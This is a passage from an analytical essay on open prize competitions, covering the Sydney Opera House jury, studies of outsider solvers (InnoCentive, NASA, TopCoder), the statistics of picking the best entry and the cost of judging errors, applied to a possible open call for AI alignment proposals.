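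Boyd's testimony is the closest to the event. He visited Saarinen's office in Detroit a day or two after Saarinen got back from Sydney, and found him full of enthusiasm for the design and convinced that its selection was "all his own doing". This is good evidence of what Saarinen believed but weaker evidence of what happened, since people tend to overrate their own part in a decision, and Boyd, who published his account eight years later, says he could only guess at what went on in the room. Carter and Tyrrell add that Saarinen drew two sketches of the building to persuade his colleagues, one of them a view from the water. At least one colleague therefore probably needed persuading, but this also fits Ashworth's version, because Saarinen might have made the sketches for Ashworth and Parkes when Martin already agreed with him.

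If the popular story is true, three qualified judges rejected entry 218, the eventual winner. In that case, with a different fourth judge, or if Saarinen had arrived even later, the prize would have gone to someone else and few people would have heard of the design. The open call brought the idea in, but its selection depended on a single appointment to the jury.

Ashworth's version is slightly more reassuring, because two people came to support the design independently and the design might have won without Saarinen. But according to the online exhibit, Ashworth and Parkes were content to follow the two more experienced men, so the jury's unanimous vote represents at most two independent opinions.

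Saarinen was designing a roof much like Utzon's. He may have been enthusiastic because he understood the potential of such a roof better than the other judges did, or simply because he liked his own style. The similarity gave him a reason to be generous, whereas several of the longitude judges had a reason to be hard on Harrison because they had worked on a competing method. Saarinen also knew Utzon quite well and could have recognized his style in an unnamed drawing. We can't tell from the building's success whether Saarinen was a good judge or a biased one who was lucky, because nobody built the other designs for comparison.

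### The shells

A thin sheet of concrete can span a large space if it has the right curve, just as an eggshell is strong for its thickness. Such roofs were fashionable in the 1950s. Boyd writes that Saarinen had his staff make large models until he liked the shape, then sent it to engineers, who worked out how thick the concrete should be and where to put the steel. He had recently finished a dome this way at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, though he ran into difficulties. He and many other architects assumed that engineers could build Utzon's roof as well.

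Builders could not construct the Opera House as drawn. The curves in the competition drawings followed no definite geometry, and the engineering firm Ove Arup & Partners tried about a dozen schemes between 1957 and 1963, including parabolas and ellipsoids. The main problem was that every part of every shell had a different curve, so each piece would have needed its own mould, at enormous expense.

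In 1961 the designers solved the problem by cutting all the shells from the surface of one imaginary sphere with a radius of 75 metres. A sphere curves by the same amount everywhere, so the builders could cast ribs of different lengths in the same moulds, and the engineers could calculate the stresses at any point. Boyd credits Utzon with the idea, but some of the engineers remembered it coming out of joint discussions, and the question has never been settled. Google Arts & Culture's *The Spherical Solution* quotes a letter in which Utzon told Ashworth that the previous three years' work had been "the background for arriving at this magnificent solution". The public first saw the finished roof design in 1962, five years after the award.

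Even then it was hard to build. H. R. Hoare, who managed the final stage of construction for the main contractor, reports in *The Sydney Opera House The Contractor and Some Aspects of Stage III* (1973) that the techniques for the roof were so new that nobody expected a builder to quote a fixed price. The government instead paid the contractor's costs plus a set fee. The finished roof rests on concrete ribs that are feet thick, rather than being the thin shell of a few inches that Utzon had imagined.

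The jury was right that shells very like those in Utzon's drawing could stand on Bennelong Point. But the drawing contained no method for building them, and people the jury had no part in choosing spent years developing one. The National Library of Australia's *Sydney Opera House* (2023) calls it "fortunate" that Utzon and Arup formed such a good partnership. *Respecting the Vision*, the Sydney Opera House's conservation plan, credits the engineers, contractors and manufacturers alongside Utzon.

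### The cost

The first cost estimate was £3.5 million, or A$7 million after Australia changed its currency in 1966. Ove Arup later said that "some unfortunate Quantity Surveyors" had produced it "under duress in a few hours", according to Dan Davies, in *the sydney opera house exam question*. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, regard it as a deliberate underestimate, meant to get the project approved before an election. It may have been both rushed and deliberately low. Nobody could have made a reliable estimate anyway, because the roof did not yet have a structural design.

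Construction began in March 1959, before the drawings or the money were ready. Cahill feared a later government would cancel the project and told his staff to "make such progress that no-one who succeeds me can stop this". The builders therefore started on the platform without knowing what it would have to carry. The columns were too weak for the roof, and the builders had to replace them.

The building opened in October 1973, ten years late, at a cost of A$102 million. That is about 14.6 times the estimate, an overrun of 1,357 percent, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues round to 1,400. Guinness World Records lists it as the largest proportional increase in cost for a building project. Comparing the final cost with the estimate is a little unfair, since the figures aren't adjusted for 16 years of inflation and the organisers changed their requirements along the way.

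The roof does not account for most of the overrun, although Boyd may have been right when he wrote in 1965 that most of the money had gone on its thick concrete. Hoare's figures, which add up to about $100 million, attribute $12.5 million to the contract for the roof shells, $56.5 million to completing the building afterwards, and another $9 million to stage equipment, lighting and the organ. Some of the shells' cost must be included under other headings, such as the $16.5 million for fees and other costs. Much of the overrun came from the interior, which both Utzon's drawings and the Brown Book had described only vaguely.

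Utzon did not finish the building. A new state government took office in 1965 and gave control of the payments to its minister for public works, Davis Hughes. Hughes disagreed with Utzon over costs, contracts and authority, and withheld Utzon's fees. Utzon resigned in February 1966 and left Australia for good. The concrete shells were nearly complete, but according to Hoare nobody had yet designed the walls that would close the gaps between them. Spending had reached about A$23 million by October 1966, three times the original estimate. More than three-quarters of the final cost was spent after that, under a team of Australian architects with Peter Hall responsible for the design.

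### The halls

Utzon's large hall was meant for both symphony concerts and opera, as the organisers had asked. But an orchestra sounds best in a big room where the sound lingers, while opera needs a less echoing room so that the audience can follow the words, as well as a pit for the players and a tall space over the stage for scenery. Hall decided that no design could reconcile the seating and acoustics. The national broadcaster, which ran the orchestra, argued for turning the large hall over to concerts, and the government agreed in 1967.

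By then the builders had finished the steelwork of a stage tower in the large hall, and they had to take it down. Since opera would now go in the smaller hall, they also demolished its orchestra pit to make room for a larger one. The resulting opera theatre had about 1,500 seats and a cramped pit, and was too small for the grandest productions. The concert hall had acoustic problems too. Just before it opened, the designers hung plastic rings over the stage to help the musicians hear one another, but the rings didn't help much.

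Some of these problems came from the brief rather than the jury's choice. Utzon's acoustic adviser, Lothar Cremer, said that the design for the large hall worked with 2,000 seats and that the 3,000 in the brief would be disastrous. Any other winner would have faced the same requirement, which probably could not be met. The contest had a single stage and was judged on sketches, so nobody had an occasion to discover this. The first acoustic report on Utzon's design came with the plans he presented in 1958, a year after he had won.

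### Two verdicts

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large construction projects, has criticised the project for years, although the Opera House is one of his two favourite buildings. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), he argues that the controversy did more harm by ruining Utzon's career than the overrun or Cahill's deception about it did, because the world lost the buildings Utzon would have designed at the height of his powers. He asks readers to imagine losing all but one of the buildings by Frank Gehry, the architect of the Guggenheim Museum in Bilbao. In Peter and Flyvbjerg's interview *Megaprojects and getting big things done with Bent Flyvbjerg*, he adds that the job also destroyed Hall's career.

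Flyvbjerg is right to count the masterpieces Utzon never built as a loss, but its size is hard to judge. Utzon later designed Kuwait's parliament and some smaller buildings in Denmark, so he was not quite the one-building architect that Flyvbjerg describes. Before Sydney, he had won seven of the 18 competitions he had entered, but none of those designs had been built. If he had lost in Sydney, he might have kept winning competitions without getting his designs built. The missing masterpieces are therefore a loss compared with a Sydney project that went well, but may not be one compared with no Sydney project at all.

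His criticism is also mainly of what happened after the award. The government started building before it knew what it was building, and the resulting problems slowed the work. His counterexample is the museum in Bilbao, which was equally daring but was finished on time and on budget. If he is right, an organiser can choose a bold concept without accepting a fourteenfold cost increase, provided someone completes the design before construction starts.

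The building's defenders say it was worth it. Flyvbjerg quotes two of them, Teitz and Skaburskis, who ask whether Australians really regret "those dramatic sails in the harbour", or would have had more regrets if an honest forecast had led to a decision not to build. He concedes that Australians do not regret the building. According to the National Library of Australia, about 1.5 million people a year attend performances and an estimated 10.9 million visit the site. Even with the overrun, the construction cost of roughly A$1.08 billion in 2022 prices looks affordable when spread over fifty years of performance audiences that size. It comes to about A$14 a seat, before running costs, interest and renovations.

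The arithmetic ignores who paid. A state lottery funded most of the building, and as Davies points out, most people who bought lottery tickets did not go to the opera. The arithmetic also compares the Opera House with an empty headland, when the government could have built the Philadelphia group's design or spent the money on something else. Nobody can say how many visitors a less remarkable opera house on the same magnificent site would have had. Flyvbjerg objects to false estimates in general because they can push a project ahead of better ones whose promoters were more honest.

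Teitz and Skaburskis drew on the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1967 that people take on great projects only because they underestimate the difficulties, and then turn out to be more inventive than they expected. Flyvbjerg replies that Hirschman studied only about 11 projects and admitted to emphasising the unexpected successes. In larger samples, planners who underestimate costs also tend to overestimate benefits. This objection applies to anyone who cites Sydney as proof that bold choices turn out well, because people remember the competition only because the building became famous. Davies finds that people who approve of the Opera House are much more reluctant to defend Concorde, a similar prestige project.

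### Three meanings of a good winner

The disagreement is partly about what the jury was supposed to find. Saying that a competition picked a good winner could mean any of three things.

| Meaning | What it requires | What the jury had to go on in 1957 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best concept | The design would be the best of the entries if somebody could build it | The drawings and the judges' own taste | UNESCO listed the building in 2007, but nobody can compare it with the losing designs |
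| Workable plan | Builders can follow it at a known cost, and the halls suit their purpose | Almost nothing | The roof needed a new geometry, the cost rose more than fourteenfold and the halls changed use |
| Delivered result | The finished building is worth what people gave up for it | Nothing | Most Australians think so, while Flyvbjerg counts losses that a better-run project would have avoided |

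The judges claimed the first and, as far as anyone can tell, they were right, but this took a long time to confirm. Early critics compared the roof to copulating turtles. When Australia first nominated the site for the World Heritage List in 1980, the advisers recommended waiting, partly because it was hard to assess a building that had opened so recently. The site was listed fifty years after the jury's report.

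Utzon's entry was not a workable plan, and a jury looking for one might well have preferred a more conventional design. The single-stage rules obscured the difference between choosing a concept and choosing a plan, because the prize for the best concept came with a commission to build it. The £5,000 alone was a cheap way to buy an idea. The government could have paid it, given Utzon and Arup a few years to work on the roof and the halls, and decided whether to build once they knew if the design would work. That would have avoided at least some of the demolition. But Arup thought that if building had not begun while Cahill was premier, it would probably never have begun.

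## Outsiders: what the word means and how often they win

George Molnar argued for opening the Sydney competition to architects from any country because he wanted to reach good architects whom nobody would have thought to invite. Supporters of open calls often make a stronger claim, that people from other fields are especially good at solving a field's hardest problems. The two claims concern different kinds of outsider and need separate evidence.

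### Technical and social distance

Technical distance is the gap between an entrant's expertise and the field that usually deals with the problem. Social distance is the gap in standing and contacts between the entrant and the people who run that field. A pharmaceutical chemist who has lost her job may be socially distant from pharmaceutical chemistry while knowing as much about it as anyone. An eminent physicist who takes up a problem in biology is technically distant, but can probably meet any biologist he wants to consult.

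John Harrison is the usual example of a successful outsider. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) begins with him, describing an unknown carpenter whose clock succeeded although Newton had insisted that only astronomy could work. But Newton had accepted watches in principle, so clockmaking was one of the problem's usual fields, and Harrison had been making precise clocks for years. His technical distance was small unless measured from astronomy, the field of many of his judges. His social distance was large when he first came to London, but by the commissioners' first meeting in 1737, few entrants can have had better backers.

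Jørn Utzon was also technically close to his problem, as a trained architect with a record of winning competitions. He was socially far from Sydney's architects but closer to the jury, since one of the jurors, Eero Saarinen, already knew him.

In both precedents, the open call admitted a skilled person whom the organisers would probably not have chosen, rather than a stranger to the subject who beat the specialists. The people with no related expertise who answered the longitude call, such as the shoe manufacturers and religious pamphleteers, are not known to have contributed anything useful. Two cases are too few to show how often outsiders win, and the best evidence on that comes from a company that ran hundreds of open calls.

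### The InnoCentive study

InnoCentive was a website that grew out of the drug company Eli Lilly in 2001. Firms used it to publish research problems and offer prizes for solving them, usually after their own scientists had tried and failed. Jeppesen and Lakhani call this broadcast search: publishing a problem widely instead of choosing someone to solve it. They studied 166 problems from 26 firms in ten countries, posted on the site between June 2001 and January 2005. The prizes ranged from $2,000 to $105,000 and averaged just under $30,000.

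Anyone could register, and up to 80,000 people did. They saw a short summary of each problem and had to accept terms on confidentiality and ownership to read the full statement. Firms and entrants did not know each other's identities, so the firms' scientists judged the submissions blind. They accepted at least one solution to 49 of the 166 problems, or 29.5 percent.

| Stage | People | Share who were women |
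|---|---|---|
| Opened at least one full problem statement | 14,659 | about 15.6% |
| Submitted at least one solution | 993 | 11.4% |
| Won at least one prize | 59 | 15% |

A problem counted as solved if the firm paid for a solution. For 58 percent of the problems, entrants had to prove their idea worked by sending experimental results or the chemical itself. For the other 42 percent, a written proposal was enough, so "solved" meant the firm's scientists found the proposal good enough to buy.

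To measure technical distance, Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed everyone who had submitted a solution and received 320 usable replies, 39 of them from winners. Respondents rated the problem on a scale from 1 (inside their field of expertise) to 7 (outside it), with 4 at the boundary. The researchers then estimated how distance affected the chance of winning, controlling for hours worked, familiarity with similar problems and several other factors. They also adjusted for people choosing whether to enter. Each step outwards raised the odds of winning by 3.3 percent.

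The average respondent's distance score was 2.9. The correlation that Jeppesen and Lakhani report between distance and winning implies that winners averaged about 3.3 and losers about 2.8. The typical winner was therefore working towards the edge of their own field but still inside it. *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* (Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2007), an earlier paper on the same contests, describes successful solvers as working "at the boundary or outside of their fields of expertise", which makes them sound more distant than they were.

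The result is also fragile. It depends on 39 winners, and when Jeppesen and Lakhani left out the 36 respondents who had worked in teams, the effect was slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11). About 70 percent of the respondents had worked on problems that required only a written proposal. For most of them, winning meant persuading the firm's scientists, and the study does not report whether the proposals later worked in the laboratory.

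Jeppesen and Lakhani used sex as a stand-in for social distance because other research had found that science tends to keep women out of its inner circles. They estimated that being a woman raised the probability of winning by 23.4 percent, a much larger effect than that of technical distance, and the result easily passed their statistical test. Here too the raw figures are less impressive. Among all 993 people who submitted solutions, 9 of the 113 women (8.0 percent) and 50 of the 880 men (5.7 percent) won, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The published estimate comes from the survey respondents, among whom 7 of 32 women had won, and from a model that adjusts for women's greater reluctance to enter.

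Even if the effect is real, it may be unrelated to seeing problems differently. Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that women may have entered only when they were very confident of their solution, or that equally talented men were too busy in good jobs to enter. Either would raise women's success rate. The explanation matters to an organiser because an open call can reach capable people whom employers have overlooked, even if their ideas are conventional.

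### What the distant winners brought

Individual cases show more clearly than the averages how someone from a distant technical field can win. During a drug study, one firm's researchers saw a tissue change that neither their own toxicologists nor outside ones could interpret. A protein crystallographer, who works out the shapes of proteins from how their crystals scatter X-rays, solved the problem within weeks using methods common in that field. In another contest, four people each won with a different way of using a food-grade polymer to deliver a substance. They were an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agricultural business, a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin and an industrial scientist.

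Successful outsiders at InnoCentive were usually specialists in another field, not amateurs with a new perspective. The crystallographer had a working method that toxicologists did not use, and the survey suggests that this was typical. Nearly three-quarters of winners had built at least partly on existing solutions, their own or other people's, and about 65 percent of all respondents had doctorates. Winners also tended to list slightly fewer scientific interests than otherwise similar losers.

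The way the firms chose their problems limits how far these results apply elsewhere. They picked problems they could separate from the rest of their research and describe in two or three pages, and whose solutions they could judge against stated criteria. The New York Academy of Sciences' *How an Innovation Challenge Advances Scientific Research* gives the same conditions for any problem an organisation wants to put to a contest. Jeppesen and Lakhani add that the firms may have published problems they considered less strategic, or ones they thought an outsider could solve.

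The firms' own specialists had also usually tried the problems and failed, presumably using standard methods, which left more room for an unusual one. If the firms had published problems their specialists hadn't tried, people in the field might have solved most of them quickly, and the advantage of being far from the field might have disappeared. The judges may also have preferred solutions that looked different because they had seen conventional attempts fail.

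The entrants also selected themselves, so the data leave out people who saw no connection between the problem and their own knowledge. Jeppesen and Lakhani expect that beyond some point, more distance between a solver's field and the problem would make success less likely, and they warn against concluding that the best solver is someone from a completely different field.

### NASA's experiment

An experiment at NASA's Space Life Sciences Directorate, which works on astronauts' health, partly answers the worry that organisations publish only their less important problems. In 2009 and 2010 the directorate published 14 of its most important research problems on InnoCentive and two similar platforms, for prizes of $15,000 to $30,000. Lifshitz-Assaf followed the staff for three years for *Dismantling Knowledge Boundaries at NASA* (2018). More than 3,000 people from 80 countries worked on the problems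 and sent in over 300 solutions. NASA's researchers judged three of the problems solved, six partly solved and five unsolved.

About 100 NASA staff kept working on the same problems in the ordinary way, with outside contractors and collaborators, and made no major advance on any of them in the same period. This is the closest these studies come to comparing an open call with ordinary research, but the comparison is biased towards the open call because NASA's projects normally took three to five years and the contests took three to six months, so the ordinary teams had little chance to finish.

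The three solved problems were designing a compact exercise machine, choosing the contents of a medical kit and forecasting solar storms, which can expose astronauts to dangerous radiation. The unsolved ones included protecting people from radiation and telling life on Mars apart from microbes carried there from Earth. Fourteen problems are too few to establish a pattern, but solutions to the three solved problems look easier to test than solutions to those two unsolved ones.

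The solar forecast became the experiment's best-known success. Bruce Cragin, a semi-retired radio engineer from New Hampshire, proposed using radio equipment on the ground instead of the usual satellite data. According to Lifshitz-Assaf, the best existing methods gave one or two hours' warning and were right half the time. Cragin's gave eight hours and was right 75 percent of the time, and NASA's physicists got 80 to 85 percent when they tested it. NASA's *Success Story*, however, gives his forecast window as 24 hours, and Federal News Network's *Crowdsourcing Solar Flare Predicition* (2010) said the algorithm "may be a first step". Lifshitz-Assaf counts 11 submissions to this contest, while Federal News Network counted five.

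Cragin was clearly a social outsider to NASA, but it is harder to assess how far his technical knowledge was from the problem. Lifshitz-Assaf places his approach completely outside the study of the sun, but solar activity disturbs radio signals, so radio engineers have professional reasons to know about it. His job title probably makes him sound further from the problem than he was.

In a survey of nearly 3,000 people who had entered seven NASA prizes, 81 percent had never before responded to a government request for proposals. This is good evidence that the prizes reached people beyond NASA's usual contractors. It doesn't show how well those people did, because the figure covers all entrants, not just winners.

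Some NASA researchers felt that the contests took away the part of the job they had joined to do, and one leading scientist called the idea "quite a slap in the face". Over the next two years, 43 percent of the staff in the study changed how they worked to let outside knowledge in, while 33 percent resisted, some by appearing to adopt the method without using the solutions. At a planning meeting after the experiment, several staff were willing to offer only marginal problems for the next round. An organisation that runs an open call may therefore fail to use a solution it finds, or its staff may hold back the problems that matter.

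### Carpenters, roofers and skaters

Entrants at both InnoCentive and NASA chose their own problems, so the results mix the effect of distance with the effect of who decided to enter. Franke, Poetz and Schreier (2014), in *Integrating Problem Solvers from Analogous Markets in New Product Ideation*, avoided this by giving everyone the same problems. They telephoned 71 carpenters, 71 roofers and 71 inline skaters, and asked each for ideas on a carpenter's dust mask, a roofer's safety belt and a skater's kneepads. All three products were so uncomfortable that people often didn't wear them.

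Each person had about five minutes per problem, and together they produced 639 ideas. Eight experts, each from one of the three fields, rated the ideas for their own field without knowing who had suggested them. Ideas from people in the other two fields were rated 0.19 standard deviations more novel and 0.22 less useful than insiders' ideas, after adjusting for age, creativity, time spent and other factors. Both effects are small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen outsider's idea would be more novel than an insider's about 55% of the time and less useful about 56% of the time.

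Greater distance strengthened both effects. Roofers and carpenters both work in building, and their ideas for each other's equipment differed less from insiders' ideas than did ideas that crossed between the building trades and skating. The novelty advantage was also larger among the most novel ideas, at 0.34 standard deviations around the 95th percentile. That matters for an open call because the organiser needs only one very good idea. But an extremely novel idea may still be useless, and Franke and colleagues found no similar pattern for usefulness.

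On these figures, a technically distant person picked at random is not clearly a better choice than an insider. This is compatible with the small advantage at InnoCentive, because people there chose which problems to work on. A crystallographer reading a list of toxicology problems can ignore all but the one her methods fit, whereas a roofer telephoned by a researcher has to say something about kneepads. If that choice explains the difference, much of the benefit of an open call comes from letting people judge whether they have something relevant to offer. They can do that only if they understand the problem, which Franke and colleagues had made easy by describing each one in a few plain sentences.

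### The argument for broadcast search

We can now state the case for expecting outsiders to solve a published problem as five premises.

1. Somebody outside the organiser's circle has knowledge that would solve the problem.
2. That person will see the call.
3. They can understand the problem from the published statement, well enough to notice that their knowledge applies.
4. They will spend the time needed to work out an answer.
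5. The judges will recognise the answer as a good one.

The call succeeds only if all five are true. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, that would happen about a third of the time.

There is good evidence that people outside a firm have useful knowledge about laboratory and engineering problems. Outsiders solved 49 problems, most of which the firms' own scientists had failed to solve, and some of the solutions came from fields the firms had not thought of consulting. Lakhani and colleagues also found that problems were more likely to be solved when they attracted submissions from people with a wider range of scientific interests, whereas the number of submissions made no clear difference. This may be partly because a problem with many possible solutions attracts more varied people and is also easier to solve.

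Success rates varied widely between fields. Firms accepted solutions to five of seven problems in biology and 22 of 71 in chemical synthesis, but only one of 16 in analytical chemistry and none of 11 in biochemistry. The samples are small, but the variation is a reason not to apply the overall rate of 29.5 percent to a new subject. Nobody can say in advance whether alignment problems would be solved as often as those in biology or as rarely as those in biochemistry, or whether anyone outside the field already has the missing knowledge.

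Whether the right person sees the call depends mostly on the organiser. InnoCentive sent a weekly email to a list of people who had asked to hear about scientific problems, but on average only about 240 people opened each full problem statement. An organiser with a single prize has no such list and must rely on publicity, which reaches people through the channels they already follow. The longitude reward was famous across Europe, yet Tobias Mayer's friends had to press him to send in his tables.

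These studies are hardest to apply to other subjects when it comes to whether entrants can understand the problem, because each organiser had made the problem easy to understand or had chosen one that already was. InnoCentive's staff helped the firms rewrite their problems for scientists in other fields, but they left in some technical language. One statement asked for a way to make a "protected unnatural amino-acid in its enantiomerically pure form", which means little to anyone who hasn't studied chemistry. But chemists of every kind can read a structural formula, as can many biologists and materials scientists, so several fields shared the vocabulary. Chemical synthesis accounted for 43 percent of the problems, and many of the entrants who called themselves outsiders must have come from another branch of chemistry.

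A problem statement can also be easy to read but hard to understand. The Longitude Act stated its target in miles, which any sailor could follow, and the target contained most of what an inventor needed to know. "Make an AI system that lets people correct it" is just as plain, but it leaves out how hard it is to tell whether a system has the intended aim or only behaves well in tests. A biologist or lawyer might respond with a proposal that alignment researchers abandoned years ago. A longer statement could explain why the obvious answers fail, but it would be harder to read and might use terms that only people in the field know.

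Difficulty of this kind also affects the time entrants must spend. At InnoCentive, only about 7 percent of the people who opened a problem statement submitted a solution. People were less likely to submit when they had to prove by experiment that their solution worked. Those who did submit spent 43 hours on average, and winners spent 112. The study's averages imply about 1,640 submissions for 75 prizes, so each had about a one in 22 chance of winning. At the average prize, the expected winnings were about $1,350 per submission, or a little over $30 an hour. The true figure was probably lower because problems with smaller prizes drew more entries.

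Highly trained people will evidently work on those terms for a week. Lakhani and colleagues found that winners were more likely than losers to enjoy the problem for its own sake and to have free time. Winners also wanted the money. We can't tell from the figures whether the same people would spend three months learning a new field before starting. People who already know the field can skip those months, so a call that requires a lot of background will favour insiders even if it is open to everyone.

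Most of the evidence on whether judges recognise a good answer comes from problems with published criteria, and some of the answers came with experimental results. NASA's physicists could compare Cragin's forecasts with what the sun did, whatever they thought of his use of radio equipment. Without such a test, judges have to rely on their own sense of what is likely to work, and may mark down an idea because it is unfamiliar. This may have happened in the safety-gear experiment. Franke and colleagues did not build the masks, belts and kneepads, so the lower usefulness scores for outsiders' ideas are the opinions of experts from each field. Those ideas may have been less useful, or may only have looked that way to people who knew the existing equipment well.

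## How good the winning entry is: number of entries, their spread and the judges' errors

An organiser who publishes a problem usually needs only one good answer. New South Wales built one of the 233 or so designs it received, and the firms on InnoCentive ignored the submissions they did not pay for. Weak entries take up the judges' time but otherwise do little harm, so the average entry matters far less than the winner. How good the winner is depends on how many people enter, how much their entries vary in quality, and how well the judges can tell good entries from bad ones.

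### The best of many entries

Suppose every entry has a true quality, meaning how well it would do what the organiser wants if somebody carried it out. Suppose these qualities are independent and follow a bell curve. The standard deviation measures their spread, and about two-thirds of entries lie within one standard deviation of the average. The table gives the expected quality of the best entry, first in standard deviations above the average and then on a scale where the average entry scores 50 and the standard deviation is 10 points.

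| Number of entries | Expected best, in standard deviations above the average | Expected best on the 50-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 58 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 65 |
| 35 | 2.1 | 71 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 75 |
| 233 | 2.8 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 82 |

After the first few dozen, extra entries do little to improve the best one. A publicity campaign that raised the number of entries from 100 to 233 would improve the best entry by about three points.

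Widening the spread of entries raises the expected best more than adding entries does. The expected best is the average plus the standard deviation times the figure in the second column, so a standard deviation 11 percent larger raises it as much as those 133 extra entries. With 100 entries, doubling the standard deviation raises the expected best from 75 to 100. Without a wider spread, an organiser would need about two million entries to reach 100.

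An open call can be worthwhile even if it lowers the average quality of entries. If entries from people in the field averaged 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and outsiders' entries averaged 45 with a standard deviation of 15, the best of 100 entries from the field would score about 75 and the best of 100 from outsiders about 83. This argument for inviting outsiders depends on their entries varying more in quality, which nobody has shown. In the experiment with carpenters, roofers and skaters, outsiders' ideas were slightly less useful on average, and the researchers found no sign that the best of them made up for it.

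The quality of entries may also not follow a bell curve. If most entries are poor and a few are extraordinarily good, as in an exponential distribution, the best of 100 lies 4.2 standard deviations above the average and the best of 233 lies 5.0 above it. The extra entries then improve the best one by almost three times as much as they would under a bell curve. But similar entries add less than independent ones would.

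An entry can also rank high without working. When a problem has no partial solutions, the organiser should ask how likely it is that any entry works. If one proposal in a thousand would work, 233 independent proposals have a 21 percent chance of including at least one that does. In the other 79 percent of cases, the judges can still rank the entries and award a prize, but the winner does not work.

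### Rivals and effort

Entrants may also work less hard when they have more rivals, because each has a smaller chance of winning. For this reason economists generally advised organisers to restrict entry, and in some of their models the ideal number of competitors was two. Terwiesch and Xu's model in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (2008) includes both this loss of effort and the benefit of more attempts, and either can outweigh the other.

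*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tests which is larger in practice, using records from TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to write algorithms. TopCoder divided the entrants in each contest into virtual rooms and gave every room the same problems. It aimed for 20 people to a room, but most rooms had between 15 and 20 because some people who had signed up never appeared. They had not seen the problem or their rivals' names, so it is unlikely that either kept them away. The researchers could therefore compare rooms that differed mainly in size, adjusting for the competitors' past performance. They had 9,661 room results on 645 problems from 2001 to 2007.

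Each additional rival lowered the average score in a room, typically 283, by about 4.6 points. The best score fell by only 0.9 points, too little to distinguish from no change. Having one more attempt at a high score roughly made up for the competitors' reduced effort.

An extra rival lowered the best score by 5.5 points on problems from a single branch of programming or mathematics, but raised it by 2.2 points on problems that combined several branches. About half the problems were from a single branch and had a standard method. One of these asked how many playing cards it takes to build an overhanging bridge of a given length, and 82 percent of the 264 submissions were correct. A problem about passing and shooting in basketball combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and 47 of the 338 people who opened it submitted a program that passed the tests.

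Boudreau and colleagues conclude that organisers should admit everyone only when nobody knows which approach will work. The contrast between the two types of problem is fairly well supported, but judging by the standard errors, the gain of 2.2 points could be due to chance. The study is also a weak guide to large open calls. Going from 15 entrants to 20 raises the expected best by only 0.13 standard deviations in the model above. The programmers also competed in short online rounds and could see who else was in the room, whereas someone deciding whether to spend three months on an alignment proposal will not know whether there are 50 rivals or 5,000.

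Still, alignment has no standard method, so it resembles the mixed problems more than the playing cards, and the evidence gives no strong reason to restrict entry. But TopCoder's software scored every program automatically, so the program with the best score in a room always won, with no jury that could overlook it.

### What judging errors cost

Judges who can only read the entries will sometimes fail to pick the best one. Judging accuracy is the correlation between their scores and the entries' true quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose scores are unrelated to quality.

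The entry with the highest score is usually good, but also overrated. If the judges' accuracy is 0.5, an entry they place 2.8 standard deviations above the average will, on average, be only 1.4 above it. In general, the expected quality of the winner is the judging accuracy times the expected maximum from the first table.

A correlation is hard to picture, but it can be converted into something more familiar, the chance that a judge who sees two randomly chosen entries prefers the better one. If quality and errors both follow bell curves, that chance is

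1/2 + arcsin(accuracy)/π,

where arcsin(accuracy) is the angle, in radians, whose sine equals the accuracy. A judge who is right 60 percent of the time is 0.10 above one half. Multiplying 0.10 by π gives 0.314 radians, or 18 degrees, and the sine of that angle is 0.31.

| Random pairs ranked correctly | Judging accuracy | Expected winner from 233 entries, in standard deviations above the average | Entries from which a perfect judge would do as well |
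|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.09 | 0.3 | Fewer than 2 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.9 | 3 |
| 64% | 0.43 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 68% | 0.54 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 2.1 | 35 |
| 100% | 1 | 2.8 | 233 |

A large contest loses most of its value if the judge is right only 60 percent of the time. Such a judge would pick the best of the 233 entries about 3 times in 100, and their winner would on average be no better than a perfect judge's pick from three entries. A judge who is right 77 percent of the time would on average pick a winner as good as a perfect judge's pick from about 35 entries.

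An organiser's spare money is usually better spent on judging first, then publicity. With 100 entries, increasing how often the judges are right from 60 to 65 percent improves the winner as much as increasing the number of entries to about 5,000. Averaging several judges' scores is one way to improve the judging. If ten judges are each right 60 percent of the time and make unrelated errors, the accuracy of their average score is about 0.72. Averaging helps less when judges make related errors because they have talked first or read the same books. The four members of the Sydney jury probably provided no more than two independent opinions.

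A wider spread of quality also helps, because judges can see large differences more easily. If the spread of the entries doubles while the judge's errors stay the same size, a judge with an accuracy of 0.31 rises to about 0.55, and the winner's expected lead over the average entry more than triples. This helps only if the extra spread is among the best entries. A call that attracts designs for perpetual motion machines also has a wide spread, but the judges can discard those in seconds and must then choose among the serious entries, which are harder to tell apart.

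### How well experts judge safety proposals

The figures of 60 and 77 percent come from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), the best available test of judgement in AI safety. *TASTE* examines whether AI models can choose between research proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 read 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's research fellowship and worked out what questions might have prompted them. It then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 questions.

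Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read the answers to each question alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared a researcher's preference with the scores from the other pair, who had taken no part in that researcher's discussion.

Researchers working alone agreed 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. After discussion, overall agreement was no better, at 49 percent. Agreement was clearly above chance only when a researcher had discussed the proposals and reported strong confidence. It was 68 percent in those cases, but they made up only 65 of the 353 comparisons.

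The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each, one researcher was strongly confident in their preference after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with those preferences an estimated 77 percent of the time. Often nobody outside the discussion had read both proposals, so the estimate uses, for each proposal, the score of one researcher chosen at random from the other pair of researchers. On the 50 pairs where someone outside the discussion had read both proposals, agreement was 83 percent.

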